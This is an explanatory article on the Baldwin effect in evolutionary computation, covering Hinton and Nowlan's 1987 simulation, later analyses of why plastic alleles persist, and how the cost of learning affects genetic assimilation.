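# Baldwin-effect experiments: what happens when selection acts only on a learner's starting point

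## What does it mean for selection to act only on a learner's starting point?

The Baldwin effect is a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that learning can steer a species' evolution even though no animal inherits what its parents learned. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896. Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn published similar ideas the same year, and the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave it its present name in 1953. Computer scientists took it up after 1987, when Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a small simulation of it.

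A Baldwin-effect experiment combines two kinds of adaptation. Over many generations, selection determines which learners have offspring, and within its lifetime each learner improves through experience. Offspring inherit the equipment their parents began life with, but nothing their parents learned. The experiments therefore bear on how far selection can shape what a learner ends up knowing or doing by acting only on how the learner starts out.

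### Terms

The genotype is an individual's inherited specification, which is DNA in an animal and usually a string of bits or numbers in a computer. The phenotype is the individual that results from the genotype after development and learning. Turney notes in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, a position paper for researchers in evolutionary computation, that many simple programs make no distinction between the two, because the string of bits is itself the candidate solution. The two differ when the individual learns. For example, a neural network is a program that computes its output by passing numbers through weighted connections. Its genotype may list its starting weights, and its phenotype is then the network after training has changed them.

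Fitness is the score that determines how many offspring an individual can expect to have. Mutation is a random change to a copied genotype. Crossover combines parts of two parents' genotypes into one new genotype.

The outer loop is the selection process that compares learners across generations and determines which starting points to copy. The inner loop is the learning an individual does within its lifetime. A starting point is everything an individual has before it learns. It may include preset connections, initial weights, a built-in way of telling good situations from bad, or the learning rule itself.

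### The generic algorithm

Most of the experiments follow one scheme:

1. Draw a population of starting points, usually at random.
2. Build an individual from each starting point and let it learn for a fixed lifetime.
3. Score each individual, either at the end of its learning or throughout its life.
4. Select parents, giving individuals with higher scores a better chance.
5. Copy the parents' starting points as they were before learning, and alter the copies by mutation and sometimes by crossover.
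6. Discard everything the parents learned, and return to step 2 with the new generation.

Biologists and computer scientists call this arrangement Baldwinian inheritance. Learning affects fitness in step 3, but step 5 ignores it.

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) describes a version without a neural network. One of its problems is to find the largest set of points in a graph with no line joining any two of them. A genotype is a string with one bit for each point, and a 1 puts that point in the set. Mutation flips each bit with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, so an offspring differs from its parent in one bit on average. "Learning" is a repair procedure that removes the point with the most conflicts, then the next, until no conflict remains. Under Baldwinian inheritance, the program scores the repaired set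 but keeps the unrepaired string in the population, so the string's survival depends on how well its repaired set scores.

### One weight under three regimes

Two other arrangements serve as comparisons. In selection without learning, the program skips the inner loop and scores individuals as they were born. In Lamarckian inheritance, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals learn and their offspring inherit what they learned.

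To see the differences in a toy case, suppose that an individual consists of a single weight and lives for five days. Each day it earns one point if its weight is 10 and nothing otherwise. If it can learn, its weight moves one unit closer to 10 each night. A learner born at 10 earns five points, one born at 8 earns three because it needs two days to reach 10, and one born at 5 or below earns nothing.

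Suppose the first generation has three individuals with starting weights 2, 6 and 8. The highest scorer becomes the only parent and has three offspring, whose mutations are −1, 0 and +1.

| Regime | First generation: starting weights | Points | Weight handed on | Second generation: starting weights | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection without learning | 2, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, drawn by lot | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
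| Baldwinian inheritance | 2, 6, 8 | 0, 1, 3 | 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Lamarckian inheritance | 2, 6, 8 | 0, 1, 3 | 10 | 9, 10, 11 | 4, 5, 4 |

Without learning, all three individuals fail equally, so selection cannot favor any of them, and the population drifts until a mutation happens to land on exactly 10. With learning, the individual born at 8 scores higher than the one born at 6, and both score higher than the one born at 2. These first-generation scores are the same under Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance, which differ only when the parent reproduces. A parent that was born at 8 and learned its way to 10 passes on 10 under Lamarckian inheritance but 8 under Baldwinian inheritance. The Baldwinian population still improves. Its best member starts at 9 in the next generation, and one of the offspring starts at 10 in the generation after that, although no individual ever passed on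 anything it had learned.

If the experimenter had scored individuals only on the last day of life, those born at 6 and 8 would have tied, since both had reached 10 by then, and selection would not have favored the better start.

The meaning of "Darwinian" varies between papers. Benito and colleagues use it for selection without learning. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a study of evolving robots, it means that the robots learn but their offspring inherit the control parameters from before learning, which is Baldwinian inheritance. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) uses the word in the same way for networks whose weights change during each trial, after which the program discards the changed weights. Some methods mix Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance, such as "partial Lamarckianism", in which the improved version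 replaces the original with a fixed probability.

Lamarckian inheritance does better in the toy case, but not in every comparison. In the work on networks with changing weights, the differences in learning curves and final scores between the two regimes were within the variation between runs. In the graph problem described above, Benito and colleagues found larger sets under Baldwinian than under Lamarckian inheritance on five of six collections of graphs.

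### Why Baldwinian inheritance is not Lamarckian

The Baldwin effect can look like Lamarckian inheritance, because behaviour that early generations had to learn turns up in later generations at birth. Turney wrote his paper largely to clear up this confusion, and its central example is a variation on the textbook story of the giraffe. A short-necked animal learns to stretch its neck to reach leaves on a tall tree. On Lamarck's account, its young are born with slightly longer necks, which requires a mechanism that rewrites the parent's genes for neck length in response to its habits. On Baldwin's account, the young inherit the same ability to stretch that the parent had. Animals that stretch well eat better and leave more young, so good stretchers become common. If being born with a longer neck and not having to stretch is also an advantage, mutations for longer necks will spread when they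 arise. The ability to stretch keeps the population going long enough for them to arise. Turney concludes that the effect is somewhat Lamarckian in its results but purely Darwinian in its mechanism.

Every regime needs a mapping from genotype and environment to phenotype, which development and learning provide. Lamarckian inheritance also needs the inverse, a way to work out from the finished phenotype a genotype that would have produced it. Turney had encountered a problem with this inverse in a system for learning to classify at low cost. The genotype was a string of bits that set the preferences of a program for building decision trees, and the phenotype was the tree it built. Building a tree from preferences and data was easy, but there was no known algorithm for recovering the preferences from the tree and the data.

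Turney expected such cases to become the rule as problems grew harder, which has turned out to be only partly right. For a neural network with a fixed layout, the inverse mapping is trivial because the program can copy the trained weights into the genotype. The mapping is harder when the genotype is a recipe for building something, such as a robot's body. Benito and colleagues note that translating improvements back into such a recipe is a design problem in its own right and sometimes impossible. The 2026 robot study had a version of this problem. One of its learning methods uses a critic, a second network that estimates how well the robot is doing, and the critic's structure depends on the shape of the robot's body. Offspring have different bodies from their parents, so even in the Lamarckian condition every robot began with a random critic.

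An experimenter who works with ordinary neural networks can choose whether offspring inherit what their parents learned. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, divide earlier research into work where learning affects only an individual's own performance and work where learned improvements pass to offspring. They relate population-based training to the second group. In that method, many networks train at once, and the program periodically overwrites the weights of the weaker ones with copies from the stronger. Baldwinian inheritance, which doesn't pass on learned improvements, gives up a direct route to improvement, but it makes the outcome easier to interpret because a newborn's abilities can come only from selection and chance variation.

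### Baldwin's proposal and its two phases

Baldwin wrote during a dispute between followers of Darwin and followers of Lamarck. Complex instincts were hard for the Darwinians to explain, because if an instinct evolves in small steps, each step should be useful, and it is difficult to see how part of an instinct would help an animal. The Lamarckians could easily explain such instincts as practised habits that had become hereditary.

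In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), Baldwin replied that intelligence makes up the missing part. An animal born with some of the right coordinations can complete them by trial, imitation or instruction, and so it survives. Baldwin gave the example of creatures that hold things with thumb and fingers on the same side. Suppose some of them discover how to set the thumb against the fingers, and this proves so useful that only the young able to learn it survive. As long as each generation learns it, the species can survive until variations arise that make it an instinct, however long that takes. Baldwin called this process organic selection. In *Organic Selection* (1897), a brief statement of the idea prepared in consultation with Morgan and Osborn, Baldwin granted that acquired changes would appear to be inherited, but wrote that they had in fact served as "the fostering nurses of congenital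 [inborn] variations".

In his 1896 review of *A New Factor in Evolution*, Cattell welcomed the clear statement that a trait may appear first as an individual adaptation and later as a hereditary one. But he objected that if the capacity to adapt is itself an inborn variation, the explanation still rests on chance variation and natural selection, and so is not new. The objection is correct, but the proposal can still be tested by experiment. The simulations add nothing to variation and selection except that individuals learn before they are scored.

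*How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) divides the proposal into two phases, and most later work uses some form of this division. In the first phase, learning makes up for the defects of partly correct genotypes, so they get to reproduce, and selection favours individuals that can learn. In the second phase, individuals born with the solution have an advantage over those that must learn it, because learning takes time and energy and usually involves mistakes. Inborn solutions gradually replace learned ones, a process biologists often call genetic assimilation. The toy case shows both phases. The weight of 8 beats the weight of 2 because learning can reach the solution from there, and the weight of 9 then beats the weight of 8 because it loses one day fewer.

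The second phase can happen only if a mutation can produce an inborn version of the learned behaviour and the environment stays the same for long enough, since an instinct suited to past conditions is worth little. Baldwin did not think that everything learned becomes instinct. He argued that in humans, inherited instincts had been broken up to make room for learning, and that much of what one generation knows reaches the next through imitation and teaching. For machines, Downing (2010) cautions in *The Baldwin Effect in Developing Neural Networks* that genetic assimilation is hard to reconcile with behaviour that a neural network controls.

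Definitions of the Baldwin effect vary in breadth, as *How learning can change the course of evolution* (2019) documents. The broadest require only that individual learning can significantly affect the evolution of a species. An experiment can satisfy that definition, or show the entire first phase, without any learned behaviour becoming inborn. Researchers also disagree about what to call the second phase. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) prefers "genetic accommodation", arguing that genetic assimilation, a term the biologist Conrad Waddington coined, should not be equated with the Baldwin effect.

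### What an experimenter can measure

Learning (the inner loop) starts over in each generation, so an experimenter can examine an individual at more than one point in its life. Three quantities are of interest.

Performance at birth is how well the individual does before it has learned anything. Experimenters measure it by switching learning off, and it is the direct test for genetic assimilation. Performance after learning is how well the individual does at the end of its lifetime. Speed of learning is how much experience it needs to reach a given standard, counted in trials, training steps or, in the toy case, days.

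Performance at birth, performance after learning and speed of learning can change independently. In the second Baldwinian generation of the toy case, the three individuals have starting weights of 7, 8 and 9. All three earn nothing on their first day and end at the target of 10, so measuring performance only at birth or only in adulthood would show no difference between them. However, they need three, two and one nights of learning, respectively. A fast learner also does not have to start close to the target. Suppose one individual starts at 6 and moves one unit a night, while another starts at 2 but has inherited a learning rule that moves it four units a night. The second starts further from the target but reaches it in two nights instead of four, and earns three points instead of one.

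Selection can improve learning without making the learned behaviour itself innate. Gupta and colleagues (2021) give the example of walking in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*. An animal that cannot learn to walk early in life is more likely to die, so selection favours any genetic change that speeds up the learning. In machine learning terms, such a change alters the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever apart from the data determines what the learner concludes. Midler and Vazquez (2026) apply the idea to artificial networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. Engineers often train such networks from random weights, whereas every brain is the product of a long history of selection. The journal eLife judged Midler and Vazquez's investigation useful and its evidence incomplete.

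## How did Hinton and Nowlan's simulation work, and why did learning help?

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) argued in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that learning can guide evolution even though, as most biologists accept, animals do not inherit what their parents learned. Some biologists had concluded from this lack of inheritance that it could not. Hinton and Nowlan supported their argument with a very small simulation of an extreme and, by their own account, unrealistic task, in which a nearly correct individual does no better than a completely wrong one. This is the purest form of the difficulty that instincts posed for Baldwin's contemporaries.

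### The model

Each individual has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one pattern of connections works, and Hinton and Nowlan compared it to a needle in a haystack. Every other pattern is useless, even if it differs from the working one in a single connection.

The genotype has 20 genes, one for each connection, and each gene comes in three variants, or alleles. A 1 means the connection is present, and a 0 means it is absent. A question mark, the plastic allele, puts a switch in the connection that learning opens or closes. Later papers simplify the description, without affecting the results, by assuming that the working pattern has all 20 connections present, so that a 1 is always right and a 0 always wrong.

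The population has 1,000 individuals. In the first generation, each gene is a 0 with probability 0.25, a 1 with probability 0.25 and a question mark with probability 0.5, so the average individual has five wrong alleles (0s), five right ones (1s) and ten plastic ones (question marks). Each individual learns by setting all its plastic connections at random, up to 1,000 times. If it hits on the working pattern, it stops and keeps that pattern. A single 0 makes success impossible, because learning cannot change that connection.

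Random guessing is a crude model of learning, but a cleverer method would have little information to use here because all the wrong combinations are equally bad. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, treats random guessing as a lower bound on what a realistic learner could do.

Fitness depends on how soon the individual succeeds:

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

Here i is the number of guesses an individual needs to succeed, or 1,000 if it never succeeds. An individual born with twenty 1s needs no guesses, so i is 0 and its fitness is 20. Success on guess 100 gives a fitness of 18.1, success on guess 500 gives 10.5, and failure gives 1. Learning therefore lowers fitness by 0.019 points per guess.

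The program then produces 1,000 offspring. As *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) describes the procedure, the program picks two parents for each offspring, with probabilities proportional to fitness, and copies the genes up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other. There is no mutation. Inheritance is Baldwinian, so the offspring of a parent that set ten switches correctly can inherit the ten question marks but not the ten settings.

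### The search without learning

Without plastic alleles there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible genotypes, and only one of them has a fitness above 1. As Turney points out, 50 generations of 1,000 individuals amount to 50,000 attempts. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, that many random draws have about a 5% chance of including the right genotype. Until it appears, everyone has a fitness of 1, so selection can't favour any genotype over another, as in the toy case without learning. Hinton and Nowlan reported that the search without learning never solved the problem.

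### The first generation of learners

With plastic alleles, an individual has a chance of success as long as none of its 20 genes is a 0. Each gene has a 0.75 probability of not being a 0, so the probability that none of the 20 is a 0 is 0.75^20, or about 0.0032. About three individuals in the first generation therefore have a chance of success.

These candidates have more to learn than the average member of the population. Among alleles other than 0, question marks are twice as common as 1s, so a candidate has about 13 plastic alleles on average instead of 10. Thirteen plastic alleles have 2^13, or 8,192, possible combinations. The chance of finding the right one in 1,000 guesses is 1 − (1 − 1/8192)^1000, or about 11%. The average chance across candidates is higher, about 18%, because candidates with fewer plastic alleles do much better. With ten, for example, the chance is 62%.

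Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated that a random member of the first generation succeeds with probability 0.000558, which leaves a 57% chance that nobody in that generation succeeds. Belew had expected about two successes per generation, but that calculation assumed the candidates had only ten plastic alleles, the population average.

So the first generation of learners often fails too. But a random learner is nearly 600 times as likely to succeed as a random individual without plastic alleles, and the learners that can succeed differ in how likely they are to do so.

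### From a spike to a slope

Since each guess costs 0.019 points, a genotype's expected fitness is 20 minus 0.019 times the average number of guesses it uses. For a genotype with q plastic alleles and no 0s, that number is

2^q × [1 − (1 − 2^−q)^1000]

The first factor is the average wait for success if guessing could continue forever. The second, the chance of success within 1,000 guesses, corrects for the cut-off. Harvey calculated the expected fitnesses in the last column of this table, and the other columns follow from the number of switches.

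| Plastic alleles (all others correct) | Switch combinations | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which each point is a genotype. Without learning, this landscape is flat at height 1 except for a single spike of height 20. Learning gives the spike sloping sides. If an individual has 13 plastic alleles, replacing one of them with a 1 raises its expected fitness by almost half, from 2.1 to 3.1, although neither version has a working network at birth. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to searching for a needle in a haystack with the help of someone who tells you only that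 you are getting close.

The slope is nearly flat at the top, where going from five plastic alleles to four adds only 0.3 points. Selection against the last few plastic alleles is therefore weak, and some of them persist. The slope is also nearly flat at the bottom. An individual with 20 plastic alleles could in principle learn the entire pattern, but 1,000 guesses are far too few, so its expected fitness is barely above 1. Learning raises fitness noticeably only when the genotype already specifies a good part of the pattern correctly.

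The slope doesn't extend to genotypes with a 0, whose fitness is exactly 1 however good their other genes are. Replacing one of several 0s with a question mark therefore brings no advantage. Selection removes the 0s only because the descendants of successful individuals displace everyone else.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. II. Developmental variability and evolutionary rate*, gives a more general account of this smoothing. The same genotype can produce different phenotypes, through learning or through accidents of development. What matters for evolution is the genotype's expected fitness, which averages over those phenotypes:

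F(x̄) = Σ p(x | x̄) f(x)

In this formula, f(x) is the fitness of phenotype x, and p(x | x̄) is the probability that a genotype whose average phenotype is x̄ will produce x. Suppose, for example, that fitness is 20 at one target value of x and 0 at all others. Suppose each genotype produces its average phenotype half the time, and each of the values one step above and below it a quarter of the time. The genotype centred on the target then has an expected fitness of 10, and its neighbours on either side have 5. The peak is lower than it would be if phenotypes didn't vary, but it is wider, so selection can move a population towards it from further away.

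In Frank's analysis, a genotype with such variability does worse than a uniform one when both are close to the optimum and better when both are far from it. The disadvantage of variability grows steeply when many traits vary at once, because most random combinations of traits are useless. The individual with 20 plastic alleles is an extreme case of this.

Learning in the 1987 model does better than plain averaging because an individual that finds the working pattern keeps it and stops producing bad ones. The peak also stays at its full height, since a genotype with no question marks has nothing left to vary. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes the same arrangement in terms of modern algorithms, with an outer loop that follows the gradient of fitness with respect to the starting point.

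### The spread of success

At first the population hardly changed. Belew, who reran the simulation, found a few successful individuals in the early generations, but almost all their potential mates carried 0s, and so did most of their offspring. But successful individuals had more offspring than others, so 1s and question marks became slightly more common. Eventually two successful individuals mated and produced offspring that could also succeed. The 0s then disappeared within a few generations, and 1s replaced many of the question marks, which produced the largest rise in average fitness. In five runs that differed only in their random numbers, the populations started and ended in much the same way, but this rapid change began in different generations.

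In Harvey's runs, very successful individuals typically emerged between generations 5 and 15. Within ten generations of the first success, half or more of the population's genes usually came from that one individual. When Harvey narrowed the fitness range from 1–20 to 1–2, the change typically came later, perhaps at generation 50, but it was just as sharp.

By the end of the original 50-generation run, the 0s had disappeared and the average individual had about eleven 1s and nine question marks. Turney notes that such an individual has an expected fitness of about 11.6, compared with about 1 for a population without learning.

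The result depends on the number of guesses matching the size of the problem. As Belew observed, ten plastic alleles have 1,024 combinations, and each individual has 1,000 guesses. With 30 connections and everything else unchanged, only one individual in about 5,600 would start without a 0. It would have 20 plastic alleles on average, and with 20 the chance of success is only 0.1%. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* puts the time to a solution in that case at more than 1,000 generations, however large the population.

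### Did learning help to find the solution or to keep it?

Hinton and Nowlan gave another reason why selection fails without learning. They argued that even if the right genotype appeared, mating would break it up, so it would leave fewer than one intact copy on average. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* shows that this is wrong for a population that starts with equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

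If the right genotype mates with a random one and the mate supplies only the last gene, the offspring has the right genotype half the time, because that gene is equally likely to be a 1 or a 0. If the mate supplies the last two genes, the chance is a quarter, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible crossover points, the chance is about 1 in 19. But the right genotype has 20 times the fitness of any other, so it gets about 20 matings as the first parent, which produce slightly more than one correct copy on average. Including matings in which it is the second parent raises the average to about two, so the right genotype should spread quickly once it exists.

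In 14 of 100 simulated runs without learning, the right genotype took over the population within 150 generations. This is close to the 13% chance that 150,000 random draws would include that genotype at all, which suggests that it was hard to find, not hard to keep.

Learning helps a population find the solution, but how much it helps depends on whether one counts organisms or guesses. A thousand learners with up to 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are genotypes in the problem without learning. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* estimates that such a population does about as well as 100,000 individuals that don't learn, so one additional individual helps about as much as ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan had rated guesses higher, writing that each can be almost as helpful as a whole new organism. Even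 at ten to one, learning saves a lot of time and energy if a guess takes much less than a tenth of what it takes to produce an organism.

How much learning helps also depends on the baseline. Fontanari and Santos measured how often the fully correct genotype, with no question marks left, takes over the whole population. With the 1987 starting frequencies, they found that learning raises this probability from about 1 in 10 million, a figure they extrapolated from easier cases, to about 1 in 6. But their population without learning still carries question marks, which are almost useless to it, and only a quarter of its alleles are correct at the start. If random 0s and 1s replace the question marks, half the alleles are correct at the start, and a population without learning also succeeds about 1 time in 6, so learners do no better by this measure. The learners' clear advantage is that they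 have working networks within a few dozen generations, although they must still learn part of the pattern.

### What the argument takes for granted

The simulation assumes that an individual can tell when it has found the working pattern and should stop guessing, which Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote. The fitness formula in effect adds 0.019 points for every trial that remains after success. If an individual with ten plastic alleles could not recognise success and kept resetting its switches for all 1,000 trials, it would have the working pattern for about one of them. At 0.019 points per trial, its fitness would be about 1.02, compared with 7.9 for an individual that stops. Without recognition, the slope would almost disappear.

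In the same footnote, Hinton and Nowlan write that the ability to recognise success must come before the Baldwin effect. They infer that some traits that are now inborn may once have been "behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors". On this view, the ancestors could recognise a good result but had to learn how to achieve it, while their descendants can achieve it from birth. Belew thought this assumption might seem absurd if it meant that an animal knows when its own neural wiring is correct. It is more plausible that an animal can recognise when it has found something good. Hinton and Nowlan gave every individual in the simulation this ability, which never fails and doesn't evolve.

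The working pattern also stays the same in every generation. The usual argument for learning is that it prepares animals for circumstances evolution cannot predict. Hinton and Nowlan accept that argument but distinguish it from the Baldwin effect, which concerns complicated adaptations to predictable parts of an environment.

Hinton and Nowlan see the main limitation as being that learning helps in this way only when the search would be hard without it. If small genetic changes already bring small gains, selection can improve the population without learning, and learning may even slow the improvement. Biologists who think evolution usually works under these conditions can therefore regard the effect as unimportant. One reason to think the conditions are common is that evolution evidently works. Hinton and Nowlan reply that this doesn't show whether small genetic changes would still bring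 small gains if organisms could not adapt during their lives.

Benito and colleagues have proved that, for one artificial problem, learning helps more as the difficulty increases. The problem uses a string of n bits divided into blocks of k bits. The score rises with each block of all 1s, counting from the left, but within the first unfinished block each additional 1 lowers the score. Selection therefore pushes that block towards all 0s. Without learning, the program can then complete the block only if mutation flips all k bits at once, and it needs on the order of n^(k+1) rounds of mutation and selection to solve the problem.

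With Baldwinian inheritance it needs only on the order of n^2 rounds, whatever the value of k. Here learning means changing one bit at a time for as long as the score improves. From any string with up to k − 2 correct bits in the unfinished block, learning leads back to the trap, so all these strings get the same score and mutation can change one into another without penalty. Once the block has k − 1 correct bits, learning can complete it. Learning helps in this problem by making scores equal around the trap, whereas in the 1987 model it makes scores rise gradually towards the single correct string.

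Learning also takes computation. On Benito and colleagues' pessimistic estimate of how much, the Baldwinian program is slower than the program without learning for two-bit blocks, equally fast for three-bit blocks and faster for larger blocks.

### Cooperation instead of learning

Cooperation, like learning, can give value to a partly correct genotype. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, used a similar simulation in which nobody learns. It has 1,024 individuals, each with 20 genes that are either 0 or 1. The program puts the individuals into random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. Successful groups stay together, and the program reshuffles the others, for up to 20 rounds. Members of a group that succeeds in the first round are 20 times as likely to become parents as individuals whose groups never succeed.

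At the start, each gene has a 30% chance of being a 1, so the average individual has six correct genes and about one of the 256 groups succeeds. The average number of correct genes then rises quickly to 16 and more slowly towards 20. In the same simulation without cooperation, the population does not find the solution. An individual with six or ten correct genes benefits from them when its partners have the genes it lacks, just as a learner benefits from a partly correct genotype when it can guess the rest.

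Here too, selection weakens as the number of correct genes approaches 20. If everyone has 16 correct genes, a group of four succeeds 97% of the time, so there is little pressure to acquire the remaining four genes. When Houghton gave individuals with all 20 correct genes priority as parents within their groups, the average number of correct genes rose rapidly to 20.

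## Does what is learned become inborn?

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation ended after 50 generations with about 45% of the alleles still plastic, so the average individual had to learn almost half of the pattern, as its ancestors had. In the published figure, the share of plastic alleles seems to have levelled off, so genetic assimilation apparently stopped halfway.

Selection against the last few question marks is weak, as Hinton and Nowlan noted. That would explain why the number falls slowly once two or three remain, but not why it stops falling at nine. Replacing one of nine question marks with a 1 raises expected fitness by almost a third, from 11.6 to 15.2, and selection that strong should act quickly.

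### Why question marks persist

Harvey ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations. The share of question marks fell well below 45% but not to zero, ending between 6% and 20%, with an average of 11%. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one gene was a question mark in every individual. Without mutation, the population could not regain the 1s it had lost at that gene, so complete assimilation had become impossible in those runs.

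Harvey measured the strength of selection, s, as the proportional gain in expected fitness from replacing one of q question marks with a 1:

s = [F(q − 1) − F(q)] / F(q)

| Question marks (all other alleles correct) | Gain from replacing one, s | 2sN for a population of N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 307 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 65 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 15 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.8 |

The last column matters because selection competes with genetic drift, the random change in how common an allele is. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 individuals have a question mark at some gene and that it doesn't affect their fitness. The next generation will probably have 10 or 15 more or fewer, and the generation after that will start from the new number. Eventually either everyone or no one will have the question mark. Without selection, the probability that everyone ends up with it equals its current share,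 here 30%.

To combine drift with selection, Harvey borrowed an equation that physicists use for diffusing particles. If x is the share of the favoured allele, and one repeats the experiment many times without mutation, the results spread out in proportion to

(1 + sx)^(2N) / [x(1 − x)]

The denominator concentrates the results at the two ends, where one allele has taken over completely. The numerator makes the end where x is 1 more likely than the other by a factor of about e^(2sN). When 2sN is far below 1, this factor is close to 1, so the population is almost as likely to settle on the worse allele as on the better one.

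Even for the last question mark, however, 2sN is 3.8, and one of Harvey's populations had settled on question marks at four genes, where 2sN is about 15. Drift would rarely produce that result if 1s and question marks started out equally common. Harvey's explanation is that hitch-hiking had made them unequal. When the genes of the first very successful individual spread through the population, its question marks spread along with its 1s, even though they gave it no advantage over individuals with 1s in the same places.

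A standard formula from population genetics shows how much this head start matters. A favoured allele with a starting share of p takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−2sNp)) / (1 − e^(−2sN))

When 2sN is 3.8, a 1 allele that starts at a frequency of 50% takes over more than 87% of the time, but one that starts at 5% takes over only 18% of the time. Even when 2sN is 15, a 1 that starts at 5% is lost almost half the time. Strong selection for the first successful genotype leaves some genes with very few 1s, and by then selection is too weak to make them take over reliably.

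This explains why some question marks persist, but not why the 1987 figure shows so many. Harvey could not reproduce its 45% and suggested that some peculiarity of the original program caused it, or that the hand-drawn graph was only a rough indication.

Belew had explained the remaining question marks differently. In Belew's version of the simulation, they still made up about 30% of the alleles after 500 generations, and Belew believed that their share was falling toward zero, but extremely slowly. If everyone has six question marks except one individual with five, that individual can expect only 3.2% more offspring than the others, a figure Harvey's table also gives. Belew concluded that the fitter individual has almost no chance of leaving more offspring than average, so the population stalls. Harvey replied that this is nearly the opposite of the truth, because the number of offspring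 varies a great deal by chance, and this variation eventually removes the 1s from some genes.

Belew's account implies that a long enough run would complete the assimilation, while Harvey's implies that most runs can never complete it. The 19 populations that had lost their 1s at some gene support Harvey's account. Belew's program may have produced less drift, because later versions of the software it used keep each individual's number of offspring within one of the expected number. But Harvey could not explain Belew's 30% either.

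### Running the simulation to the end

Fontanari and Santos objected that the 1987 figure does not demonstrate the Baldwin effect. It shows the 0s disappearing while question marks remain common, which means only that selection favours the ability to learn. The question marks would also have to disappear to show that what is learned becomes inborn. Fontanari and Santos therefore ran the simulation at least 100,000 times for each setting and followed each run until the fully inborn pattern had taken over or one of its 1s had become impossible to recover.

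With the original settings, 16.7% of runs reached complete assimilation, taking an average of 2,026 generations, about 40 times the length of the original run. At that rate, about three of Harvey's 20 runs should have succeeded, but at most one still could. A shortfall that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

An inborn pattern also has to survive mating. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* reports that, contrary to Hinton and Nowlan's argument, the correct genotype can spread despite mating. This result does not depend on having only one crossover point per mating. With a 15% chance of crossover between each pair of neighbouring genes, or almost three crossovers per mating on average, the correct genotype still took over in 12 of 100 runs. Fontanari and Santos accept this correction but add that it makes little difference for the 1987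 starting frequencies, from which a population without learning almost never produces the correct genotype. However, if question marks are rare at the start and 0s and 1s are about equally common, learning lowers the chance that the fully inborn pattern will take over.

### The cost of learning

Selection removes question marks only because each guess lowers an individual's fitness. In the 1987 model, the loss per guess is 19 points divided by the maximum number of guesses. Fontanari and Santos varied this maximum. When it is very low, hardly any individuals can learn the pattern, and when it is very high, each guess lowers fitness so little that an individual with a few question marks is almost as fit as one with none. The best maximum for complete assimilation was about 2^(0.4L), where L is the number of genes. For 20 genes, that is about 256 guesses, roughly a quarter of what Hinton and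 Nowlan allowed.

An individual with one question mark needs two guesses on average, which lowers its fitness by 0.038 points if it is allowed 1,000 guesses per lifetime and by 0.15 points if it is allowed 256. The smaller allowance thus raises 2sN for the last question mark from 3.8 to about 15, so drift is much less likely to preserve it.

When individuals inherited different maximum numbers of guesses, between 1 and 2,000, selection favoured the larger ones rather than this best value. An individual that succeeds on guess 100 loses 1.9 fitness points if its maximum is 1,000 but only 0.95 if its maximum is 2,000. A larger maximum therefore benefits the individual but makes complete assimilation less likely. Part of this conflict comes from the fitness formula, which subtracts less for each guess when the maximum is larger. A fixed deduction per guess would remove that advantage.

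Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, tested more directly the role of learning's fitness penalty. If two individuals end up with the same behaviour, the one with the smaller penalty has more offspring, and this difference can drive assimilation.

In Mayley's experiment, the genotype is a string of 20 bits, and the goal is a phenotype of twenty 1s. Each of the 100 individuals can improve its phenotype by changing one bit. Its fitness is the number of 1s it has after learning, with or without a penalty of 0.5 for learning. Parents reproduce without mating, and one offspring in ten has a mutation in a single bit. The populations evolved for 100 generations, and Mayley averaged the results of 20 runs.

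When learning carried no penalty, populations reached the goal faster than populations without learning, but only about 15% of individuals had all twenty 1s at birth. Even this 15% was not due to assimilation, because an individual born with nineteen 1s could learn the last one and score just as well, and Mayley calculated that mutation alone would give about 18% of the population all twenty. With the penalty, about 90% had all twenty at birth. Most of the others were new mutants, so assimilation had gone about as far as the mutation rate allowed.

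For convenience, experimenters often score individuals only at the end of their learning, as in supervised training followed by a test. The time and mistakes that learning took then have no effect on the score. Mayley concluded that such an experiment will not produce assimilation unless it adds an explicit penalty for learning. Scoring individuals throughout their lives makes a separate penalty unnecessary, because time spent learning and mistakes already lower the score.

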